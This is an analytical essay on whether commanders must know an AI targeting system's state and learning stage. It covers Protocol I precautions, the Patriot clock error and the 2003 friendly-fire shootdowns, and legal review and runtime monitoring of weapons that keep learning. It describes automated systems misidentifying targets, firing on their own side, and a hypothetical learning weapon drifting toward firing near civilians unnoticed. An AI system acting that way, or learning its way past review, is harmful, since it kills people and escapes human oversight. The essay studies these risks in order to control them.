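# Whether a Commander Must Know an AI System's State and Learning Stage to Use It Lawfully

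## The legal duties of a commander and the ways an AI system changes

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits how armed forces may fight and places some duties on the individual who orders an attack. Lawyers have not settled whether that person must know how an artificial intelligence (AI) system has changed since its last test. Suppose that in April a defence ministry tests and approves software that finds military vehicles in drone video and marks them as targets. The supplier installs a new version in June and another in August. In September a commander who has never used the software receives it with the April approval and has an hour to decide whether to attack what it has marked.

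"Commander" here means the person who plans or decides upon an attack, whatever their rank. The operator is the person who runs the system on the commander's orders. Neither can learn much from the April approval about the system's state or learning stage. The system state is everything about a system at a given moment that affects its behaviour: software version, settings, running time, stored data and faults. The learning stage is how far developers have trained and tested the system, and whether it is fixed, in retraining or still learning in use.

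### What an attacker must do

Most of the law a commander needs is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this law, published the official text in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010).

Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian lorry can therefore become a lawful target when it starts carrying shells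 and cease to be one when it stops. This is a problem for software that recognises lorries by their outline, because the outline stays the same.

Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those using a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The article also contains the principle of proportionality, which makes an attack unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. This test depends on the estimate made before the attack rather than the actual outcome. If software finds the targets, the estimate should include its likely errors.

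Article 57 turns these principles into practical steps, called precautions in attack. In all military operations, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacking side must cancel or suspend the attack. It must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

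The article does not mention knowledge of the weapon, but the choice of means requires it, as an example from the 1991 Gulf War shows. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, describes advice to pilots to attack bridges in towns lengthwise, so that bombs released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. The precaution depends on knowing how the bombs tend to miss. A commander who does not know what the software tends to mistake for a tank cannot take the equivalent precaution.

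The duty to verify targets raises the issue more directly, because when software has identified a target, verifying it means either checking it by other means or having grounds to trust the software. Quéguiner adds that if time has passed between planning and attack, the attacker must update the information about the target. He was referring to changes in the target. Expecting a commander to also ask whether the software has changed would be a small extension of this duty, though the treaty text does not include it.

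Rank does not determine who has these duties. When joining the Protocol, some states declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level. A speaker at the Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law found no basis for that limit in the text and said the duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take the precaution (IIHL, 2021). The duty to cancel an attack applies most broadly. Quéguiner reads it as a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces who learns something during an operation that the planners did not know. On that reading, an operator who sees the software marking farm tractors as rocket launchers would have to stop and report it, regardless of the order.

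The commander need not find out everything in person. Quéguiner accepts that planners nearly always rely on intelligence services and that nobody can expect them to have personal knowledge of the target. The intelligence staff answer for unreliable information, and the commander answers for a wrong decision that comes from incompetence, negligence or bad faith. If the same reasoning covers software, the ministry's testers have roughly the same role as the intelligence staff, which helps a commander whom the testers misinformed more than one who never asked them.

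Much then depends on the word "feasible", which broadly means practicable in the circumstances. Several states explained how they interpret it when they joined the treaty, and the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces their declarations. Algeria refers to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. Belgium counts military considerations as much as humanitarian ones. According to Quéguiner, Britain's statement at signing stressed the success of military operations, and Britain added humanitarian interests when it ratified.

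The declarations also differ on which information counts, and this matters for the September case. Austria treats the information "actually available at the time of the decision" as decisive. Belgium refers to relevant information that is available and "that it has been feasible for him to obtain", so the commander's effort to find out also counts. A commander who could have read a list of changes in ten minutes, and did not, arguably has a better defence under the Austrian wording than under the Belgian.

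Under either wording, the duty requires a good-faith effort, and people who make that effort can still be wrong. According to Quéguiner, a state is responsible under international law for negligence but not for a mistake that happens despite all feasible precautions. Individual criminal responsibility has its own tests.

### What the state must check, and which states

Article 36 requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to conduct a legal review, which determines whether its use would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts software that helps people identify targets as a means of warfare, so on his view the vehicle-finding software needs a review. A state that buys a system must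 do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances. How large a later change must be to require another review is disputed, especially for weapons that keep learning.

Reviewers can also approve a weapon for use only in certain conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers can approve it and give commanders a checklist that limits its use to the conditions in which it works. The checklist is the most direct way for the state's knowledge of the weapon to reach the person who orders the attack, but it is only as current as the tests it is based on.

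Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders when necessary. An adviser can explain what Article 57 requires, but may know nothing about the June update. Buchan thinks a commander and an adviser could in principle carry out a legal review in the field, but he doubts they would have the technical knowledge to review an AI system, or be able to reach experts who have it.

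By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign it. Dipublico's *40th Anniversary of the Additional Protocols of 1977 of the Geneva Conventions* lists China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and most NATO members among the parties.

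Customary law, which forms from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, also binds states that have not joined the treaty, and it covers most of the commander's duties. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), match distinction, proportionality and precautions to numbered rules of customary law, and the ICRC's online casebook pairs Article 57 with customary rules 15 to 21. An American or Israeli commander therefore has much the same duties in an attack as a German one.

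The customary status of Article 36 is much less certain. Buchan supports it by pointing out that more than 170 states have accepted the treaty and that the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 already contained a duty of review. But researchers know of fewer than 20 states that review new weapons, though others may do so in secret. The practice of states outside the treaty carries particular weight, and it weakens the case for customary status. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises reviews without calling them obligatory.

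*The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017), an article in the Red Cross's journal, defends the opposite position, that Article 36 merely codifies a customary duty to carry out the law in good faith. Buchan's view falls between the two. All states must respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law, and he argues they cannot do so without reviewing a weapon before they field it. This duty is narrower than Article 36 because it does not apply during study and development and covers only humanitarian law. If he is right, every government owed the September commander some check on the software. On the American view, the check is a policy that a later government could drop.

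### How a system changes after approval

Developers train such a system on many thousands of labelled images of tanks, ambulances and lorries, without writing rules for what each looks like. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones supplied. The developers then test the program on new images and count its errors. The error count predicts performance fairly well in conditions like those of the test, but poorly in others. Deployment means installing the tested program in military units and using it. Buchan warns that developers often cannot explain why such a program gives the answers it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".

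In a frozen system, developers fix the learned behaviour before use, and it changes only when people install a new version. The vehicle-finding software is frozen in this sense, even though it is not the version the ministry approved. The supplier retrained it on new data, outside operational use, and shipped the result.

A new version of an AI system can make fewer errors overall but more errors in a case that matters. Suppose the April version makes 80 errors on a test of 1,000 vehicles and the June version makes 50. Of the 1,000 vehicles, 50 are farm tractors with trailers, and the April version mistakes 2 of them for rocket launchers while the June version mistakes 20. The overall error rate has fallen from 8 to 5 per cent, but the error rate on tractors has risen from 4 to 40 per cent. The supplier could detect this with a regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a change,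 if it counted the tractors separately. The commander could not see it on the screen and would know only if someone mentioned it or wrote it in a change record, a log of who altered what and when, on what data and with what test results.

Changing a setting can alter what the software marks without altering the learned program. Such software commonly gives each object a score between 0 and 1 and marks those above a threshold. A technician who thinks it is missing too many tanks might lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. If the share of civilian lorries wrongly marked then rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40, a road that carries 400 such lorries a day will produce ten false targets a day instead of two. The version number stays the same. The technician knows about the change, and an operator who can open the settings could find it, but a commander who takes over without a handover note has no reason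 to suspect it.

Learning in use, also called online or in situ learning, happens when a system changes its own behaviour from experience after armed forces have fielded it. Buchan notes that even thorough testing has limits for such systems, because they keep learning throughout their lives. For example, a group of attack drones might search for artillery and adjust after each strike. If several hits on guns under canvas set off ammunition, the software could record these as successes and within a week rank anything under canvas, including market stalls, as a likely gun. This change would occur without anyone installing an update. The supplier's copy would stay the same, and a second group of drones with other experiences might behave differently from the first. The operators would see a run of good results and then a bad one. To catch the problem earlier, somebody would have to test the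 drones again in the field.

Drift is a loss of performance caused by changes in the world while the system stays the same. Software trained on summer footage of army lorries and uncovered cars will make more mistakes once snow falls, the enemy starts moving shells in delivery vans, and civilians hang netting over their cars as protection against drones. A change record would not show this, because the software has not changed. Operators and intelligence staff are most likely to notice, because they see what is on the road. If somebody sends footage back, the supplier finds out and may retrain the system, which corrects the drift but introduces a new version with unknown faults.

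### Whose knowledge

Whether a commander must know about such changes is a question about one person's knowledge at the moment of decision. What the state's ministries, testers and suppliers must find out and pass on is a separate question. The treaty gives some support for keeping the two apart, since Article 57 places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide, and Article 36 places the duty to review on the state. The commander and the state can also fail separately. A ministry may know about the tractors and tell nobody, or a commander may suspect a fault that no one has tested for. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an earlier SIPRI study (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), lists as unresolved whether responsibility for using an autonomous weapon lies with one person or several, and how their contributions combine if there are several.

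One possible answer is that the commander must know. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using an autonomous weapon is most likely unlawful if its behaviour and effects cannot be sufficiently foreseen. It is hard to foresee a system's behaviour without knowing which version is running. Bruun and colleagues report that legal experts at a SIPRI meeting in Stockholm in November 2022 thought a user should be aware of six kinds of information, including what the weapon could strike, which features of the surroundings affect it, and the risk of malfunction or misidentification. Several of the same experts held that neither the law nor common sense can require deep technical knowledge of the programming. This answer must therefore distinguish between knowing that the software confuses tractors with launchers and knowing why, and a commander with an hour to decide seems able to learn only the first.

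Another answer is that tested reliability is enough, since commanders rely on factory and proving-ground tests rather than inspecting the fuse of every shell. This fits the effects-based reading of the law that Boulanin and colleagues describe, under which armed forces may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. But a reliability figure applies only to the version, settings and surroundings tested, so a figure from April may not hold for the system a commander uses in September. Bruun and colleagues also find no maximum failure rate in humanitarian law against which to compare the figure, and no agreement on how much uncertainty an attacker may accept.

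The remaining answer is that the state must know how the system has changed and tell the commander what matters for the attack. Buchan's conditional approvals lend some support to this answer. It places a light burden on the commander, who might only need to read one line stating that the June version mistakes tractors for launchers. But testers must correctly guess what will matter to a commander they have never met, in a place they have not seen. The information also goes only from the ministry to the front, while evidence of drift usually has to come from the front.

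## Patriot missile batteries in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its software was frozen and did not learn, though engineers issued six new versions during the 1991 war with Iraq. Its accuracy still depended on how long the crew had left it switched on. In February 1991, engineers corrected a software fault after receiving evidence of it from the field, but the new version reached a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, a day late.

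### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. A congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out why the Patriot defense had failed. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery responsible for that sector had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart and did not fire at the Scud.

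To track a Scud, the radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected an object with a Scud's characteristics, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the area where it should appear next, called the range gate. The system then ignored everything outside the gate, so if the computer put the gate in the wrong place, it could not track the Scud.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number that reached 36,000 after an hour. The program multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, and a tenth has no finite binary form, just as a third has no finite decimal form. In binary, a tenth begins 0.000110011001100 and continues forever. The Patriot's computer kept only 24 binary digits, so its stored value for a tenth was too small by about 0.000000095.

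The clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick. A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 ticks, so over that time it lost about 0.34 seconds. GAO gives 0.3433 seconds.

GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed the missile travels 576 metres in 0.3433 seconds, but GAO's table gives a shift of 687 metres. GAO does not explain the difference. Every row of the table fits a speed of 2,000 metres per second, so the auditors probably used that figure instead of the speed in their text.

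| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift according to GAO (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) | Shift as a share of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 | 250% |

The choice of speed does not affect the outcome. The Patriot Project Office, the army team in Alabama that maintained the software, told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 50 per cent after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours.

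*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, by the computer scientist Skeel, addresses a gap in this account. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are slow by the same third of a second, subtracting one from the other removes the error. Skeel found that during the Gulf conflict programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but had not put it in all of the about half a dozen places where the program needed it.

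Suppose two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours. If the program uses the old conversion for both, it calculates a gap of 0.999999 seconds, and the error is harmless. If it uses the new conversion for the later pulse and the old one for the earlier pulse, it calculates 1.3433 seconds and predicts that the Scud has flown more than half a kilometre further than it has. Programmers had only partly installed the improved conversion, and this helped to cause the failure. A regression test might also have missed the fault unless the testers left the system running for a day or more. The army ran an endurance test after the war.

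### What the operators had been told

The Project Office received the Israeli measurements on 11 February. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The officials in Alabama thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February.

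On 21 February, Army officials told Patriot users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but did not specify how long was very long. The officials told GAO they had seen no need for more detail because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that draws on press reports from the time, adds that the software cassettes were in Riyadh by 24 February but did not have the highest delivery priority.

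The operators could not act on the message because, although they could count the hours since the last restart, they could not tell whether 100 was too many. Restarting set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Twelve restarts, one every eight hours, would have taken at most 18 minutes over four days. But each restart left the battery unable to defend anything for a minute or more, so a crew expecting Scuds had a reason to avoid restarting unless somebody told them when it became necessary. The Project Office could have calculated the 20-hour limit from the Israeli figures by simple proportion, but GAO found that it had not done so.

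The political scientist Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames the accident on the distance between the people who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it. Specialists knew about the fault and had a remedy, but they misjudged how crews ran the equipment. This fits GAO's evidence. Ding also argues that the army could not have prevented the accident by improving its own organisation, which seems too strong. If the message of 21 February had also told crews to restart every eight hours, the range gate would probably have stayed close enough to the missile, even with the old software.

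The battery at Dhahran failed to defend against an attack. Its crew did not break the rules on attack, because they attacked nothing, and the dead were soldiers, whom Iraq could lawfully target. The case is useful here because the operators needed only one fact about the system's state, a number of hours, which they could have used without understanding binary arithmetic. The United States had the data to work out that number but did not pass it on to them.

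### The shootdowns of 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, their Patriot missiles shot down two of their own aircraft and killed three airmen. In another incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The shootdowns are closer to the problem of a commander ordering an attack, because people fired at targets that a computer had misidentified.

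Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two modes for running the system. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly. The army at first advised against using the automatic mode, but crews needed its speed against Scud missiles in 1991, and after that war the army trusted it.

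The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and fired in self-defence.

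Several parts of the system's state contributed to the error:

- The criteria in the computer for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that could have identified the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain.
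- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. Its crew did not know that they were invisible to the check.

The board described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but the training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats and neglected both specific Iraqi threats and false alarms. The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022), a United Nations study, gives a figure of only ten seconds for operators to veto the computer's choice. The board's figure is better for the Tornado because its members had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements. They concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

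US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The finding concerns discipline and military procedure, so it does not settle what Article 57 would have required if the aircraft had been an airliner. It suggests that the command judged the crew by the training it had given them. According to the British findings, most of the faults were outside the crew's control.

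### An order that meant something else

After the Tornado, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not shoot until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April batteries near Karbala reported an incoming missile. The tactical director, the officer at battalion headquarters who controlled the batteries, wanted to prepare and ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

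Central Command's published summary differs from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary says two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each became more confident because the others agreed. Hawley says there was no missile, and that radar interference produced the track and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 nearby. The Post reports that the command centre ordered a launch, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", in violation of proper procedures, which fits Hawley's version better.

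If Hawley is right, this is the clearest case in either war of a commander who needed to know a system's state, because the batteries' mode determined whether the order was a preparation or an attack. Hawley says the director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. A handover note would help an officer who had never heard about the setting, but one who had forgotten it would need the mode clearly displayed, or practice in giving that order with the batteries in each mode. An army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, and a Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

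### Reliable against missiles, unsafe among aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A commander who asked only about the success rate against missiles would have been told that it was very high.

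The figure left out friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board estimated that, with about 60 batteries deployed, Patriots had possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, three million observations would produce three false missiles, compared with nine real ones. Hawley counts two hits on friendly aircraft among the Patriot's eleven engagements.

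The board found that the Patriot's displays, its software and the way the army operated it were poorly suited to these conditions. Crews worked under a largely automatic protocol meant for heavy missile attacks, and their training had taught them to trust the software. Puscas describes the displays as confusing and sometimes wrong. The board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training together. It also reported that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Ding's explanation is that the Pentagon bought software in a fixed sequence that left users' experience until the end, when changes were hardest to make.

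The three airmen were combatants on the same side, so these cases do not show what the law requires of an attacker who endangers civilians. But the same kind of confusion can kill civilians. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In one reconstruction that Ding reports, the ship's combat system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to a navy aircraft that was landing. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have heard about a descending aircraft. That system did not learn either, and on this account it changed a label without alerting the crew.

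Hawley argues that operators often need deep knowledge of how an automated system works to step in at the right moment, which is more than the experts at SIPRI's Stockholm meeting thought the law could require. The facts operators lacked in 2003 were mostly simple, such as the system's mode and how broad its missile criteria were, and a short briefing could have covered them. Learning when to doubt a display that looks certain takes longer. The army's inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills", which prepared crews to carry out the system's decisions more than to question them.

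The army later added incidents like those of 2003 to the course and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that by 2017 the army had not substantially lengthened the training, and that crews still moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when the testers departed from the script.

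## Legal review of a weapon that keeps learning in use

The Patriot's software changed only when engineers issued a new version, so the army could find out which version a battery was running. If a weapon learns in use, its version number alone is not enough to predict how it will behave. Zena Assaad and Tim McFarland (2023) studied what this means for legal review. One of their examples is a hypothetical autonomous weapon that has the task to "locate and shoot" targets and learns to aim slightly ahead of moving ones.

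The weapon learns simple ballistics. Suppose a pickup truck 400 metres away is driving across the line of fire at 10 metres per second, and the bullet averages 800 metres per second. The bullet takes half a second to arrive, and the truck moves five metres in that time. If the weapon aims straight at the truck, it hits the road behind it, but after learning from its misses it aims five metres ahead. Assaad and McFarland point out that the weapon's goal has stayed the same and only its method has improved. Fewer bullets go astray, which also reduces the risk to people living beside the road.

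The same process could also lead to worse behavior. If the weapon hits trucks more often when they slow down, it might come to fire mostly at junctions and roadside markets. Nobody would have instructed it to do this, and its goal would still be to locate and shoot.

### Why one review may not be enough

The stages at which Article 36 requires a review, from study to adoption, all come before use. This works reasonably well for a frozen system, because testers can examine the version that soldiers will take into battle. If a weapon learns in use, reviewers would have to assess in advance everything it might become. According to Assaad and McFarland, they would have to examine the learning algorithm, foresee every event that could change the weapon's behaviour, predict each change, and judge whether the result would be lawful. The enemy would also be trying to confront the weapon with things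 its designers had not expected.

A learning weapon's behaviour depends on what has already happened to it, so the number of histories to test grows quickly. If it can meet 20 kinds of situation, and testers want to know how it behaves after any ten of them in a row, there are 20^10 possible histories, or about ten trillion. Simulating one per second would take more than 300,000 years. Testers could skip most of them, since many histories would leave the weapon behaving in much the same way, but they would first have to know which ones to skip.

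Assaad and McFarland accept that a single review could work for a very tightly constrained system. For other systems, they think it may be impossible even to estimate with confidence how likely the weapon is to stay within the law over the long term.

Many lawyers therefore favour checks during operation, known as runtime verification. Vestner and Rossi (2021) described a growing consensus around this idea. The state would first certify a weapon for a limited set of scenarios, while admitting that its tests were incomplete. Developers would then monitor the weapon in use and report to a regulator, so that the weapon could be re-evaluated and corrected if necessary. Vestner and Rossi thought this would also reassure commanders, who would not hand critical functions to a system outside their control.

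The objection to periodic review is that Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use. The American military lawyer Hays Parks wrote in 2005 that the article's wording makes the duty "prospective". If lawyers review a weapon every Sunday and it learns to act unlawfully on a Tuesday, it may fight that way for five days before the next review, which would find the violation too late to prevent it.

Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, suggest a different legal basis, the general duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law under Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions. They consider this article a more natural basis for reviewing systems that change after fielding because it mentions neither new weapons nor the period before use. It also binds the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol. But it requires only reasonable steps to prevent violations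 and does not specify how often a ministry must check a particular weapon.

### What each review must cover

Assaad and McFarland's own solution is to keep Article 36 but change what each review covers. They argue that reviews after fielding are acceptable as long as every review, including the first, covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably be expected to learn before the next review.

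The legal review of a weapon that keeps learning in use holds only if every behaviour the weapon has now, or could learn before the next review, is lawful in the approved conditions of use. One unlawful behaviour that the weapon could learn in that time is enough to break this condition, even if the weapon has not learned it yet.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the condition determines the interval. Learning can change only the shortest distance from civilians at which the weapon will fire. This distance is 80 metres at the time of the review, and learning can shorten it by at most 5 metres a day. The reviewers have concluded that firing this ammunition at less than 50 metres in the approved area would be unlawful. After six days the weapon might fire at 50 metres, which is still lawful, but after seven it might fire at 45. A six-day interval therefore meets the condition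 but a weekly one does not, even though the weapon would pass any test carried out on the day of the review.

The state could keep the weekly schedule by slowing the learning to 4 metres a day, which would leave the weapon at 52 metres after a week. Assaad and McFarland expect that states will have to constrain learning in some way like this to fit the timing of reviews.

For real weapons, both sets are uncertain. Developers can limit how much a program's internal numbers change in a day, but a small change in those numbers can sometimes cause a large change in behaviour. The edge of L is also unclear, because lawyers disagree about how sure an attacker must be of a target. In a 2012 survey, Backstrom and Henderson found that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had asked for "reasonable belief", while at least two states told their forces to have "reasonable certainty". It is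 not settled whether a machine should meet the same standard as a person or a higher one. L can also shrink while the weapon stays the same, because a state's obligations under international law can change. Buchan argues that a state must review its weapons again when they do.

The condition is also stricter than Assaad and McFarland's wording. They refer to what the weapon might "reasonably" learn and to reviewers being "sufficiently certain", which allows a small chance that the weapon will go outside L. How small that chance should be depends partly on how many weapons there are.

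### A fleet of 200 units

If every unit learns from its own experience, each needs its own review. Alternatively, the units only collect data, and the supplier pools it, retrains the software and releases one new version to the whole fleet every week.

The table compares the two arrangements for a fleet of 200. All the figures follow from invented assumptions. Each review takes a team one day. Each unit that learns separately has a 1 in 100 chance of learning something unlawful in a given week, independently of the others, and the pooled version has the same chance of containing such a fault. The fault figures assume that no review catches the faults first.

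| | 200 units learning separately | One pooled version a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews needed each week | 200 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one fault in a week | 87% | 1% |
| Units affected when a fault occurs | Usually 1 to 4 | All 200 |
| Average number of new faulty units a week | 2 | 2 |

The average number of faulty units is the same either way, but with separate learning the fleet has one or two in most weeks, while with pooling it has none for about two years and then 200 at once.

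The amount of review work differs far more. To review every separate unit weekly, the state would need 40 teams working five days a week, all with access to weapons that may be at the front. Checking a sample would not help much. If two of the 200 units are faulty and reviewers pick 20 at random, they have a 19 per cent chance of picking at least one of the faulty units. With pooling, a single team can test the week's version before anyone uses it, which also fits the forward-looking wording of Article 36.

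A pooled fleet is, strictly speaking, a frozen system that is retrained often, rather than one that learns in use. Between releases, R contains only the behaviour of the current version. Pooling can delay the weapon's adaptation by up to a week, and the armed forces need a way to get data out and new versions in. It can also spread a lesson to places where it does not apply, for instance from empty desert to a town. For most states, the reduction in review work would probably outweigh these drawbacks, unless the enemy changes its methods every few days.

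Whether units pool their learning or learn separately also affects what a commander needs to know. In a pooled fleet, one version number identifies the learned behaviour of every unit. If the units learn separately, a commander who borrows six of them would need to know what each one has learned, and where.

### When a change makes a weapon new

A large change to a weapon may call for another review before the next scheduled one. Lawyers have proposed several thresholds for when a changed weapon counts as "new" under Article 36.

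The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) sets a low threshold for review. It covers weapons modified in a way that alters their function and, as a separate item, any weapon modified after it has passed a review. The guide also recommends a new review when new evidence appears about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the state has bought it. This recommendation could cover drift.

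The guide's drafters were presumably thinking of changes made by people. Assaad and McFarland see no difficulty in extending the idea to changes a system makes to itself. But if every modification requires a new review, a weapon that adjusts its aim after each shot would need one after every shot, which nobody could carry out.

Buchan avoids this result by requiring a new review only after a "material change", and he rejects the continuous review throughout a system's life that Australia and some scholars favour. For example, he says a state must review its network-defence software again if it modifies the software to pursue attackers into their own networks. He would not require a new review of a drone that engineers make smaller and lighter to save fuel, because the change does not meaningfully affect how the drone functions.

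The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) adopts a similar test from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. Under this test, "significant changes" require a new review, but minor ones that leave operational effects unchanged do not. According to the article, the boundary is hard to draw in practice. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* reports that the US Army also asks for a new review when soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects.

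Assaad and McFarland distinguish optimisation from new behaviour. Optimisation means getting better at a fixed goal without increasing the risk of unlawful acts, and it needs no new review. If learning creates a new kind of risk to civilians or increases an existing one, the state must review the weapon again, because it must reassess whether it is taking all feasible precautions in its choice of weapon. On this view, the weapon must not learn to fire at targets closer to civilians than the first review assumed, even if it would score more hits by doing so.

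The part about risk is essential because, if an unchanged goal were enough, the weapon that learned to fire at roadside markets would count as merely optimised. But if risk is the test, even learning to aim ahead needs a closer look. Before the weapon learned to do this, its misses landed behind the truck. Now, if it judges the truck to be moving twice as fast as it is, the bullet passes five metres in front, where there may be another car. The total risk to civilians has probably fallen, but some of it has moved to different people.

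Anyone trying to establish this would probably have to run tests. Buchan's two examples are easy to classify because engineers made the changes and can explain their purpose. Learning in use changes numbers inside a program without producing an explanation. To find out whether the risk has risen, somebody has to measure it before and after the learning, and that measurement is most of the technical work of a review.

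Checking whether learning has made a weapon more dangerous can take a great deal of testing. Suppose the reviewed version wrongly fires at civilians in 1 encounter in 1,000, and learning has doubled this to 2 in 1,000. By the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 23,500 encounters with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A computer can simulate that many, but the result depends on how closely the simulated civilians resemble real ones. Distinguishing optimisation from new behaviour therefore reduces the legal work somewhat but does little to reduce the testing.

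### Fixed limits outside the learning part

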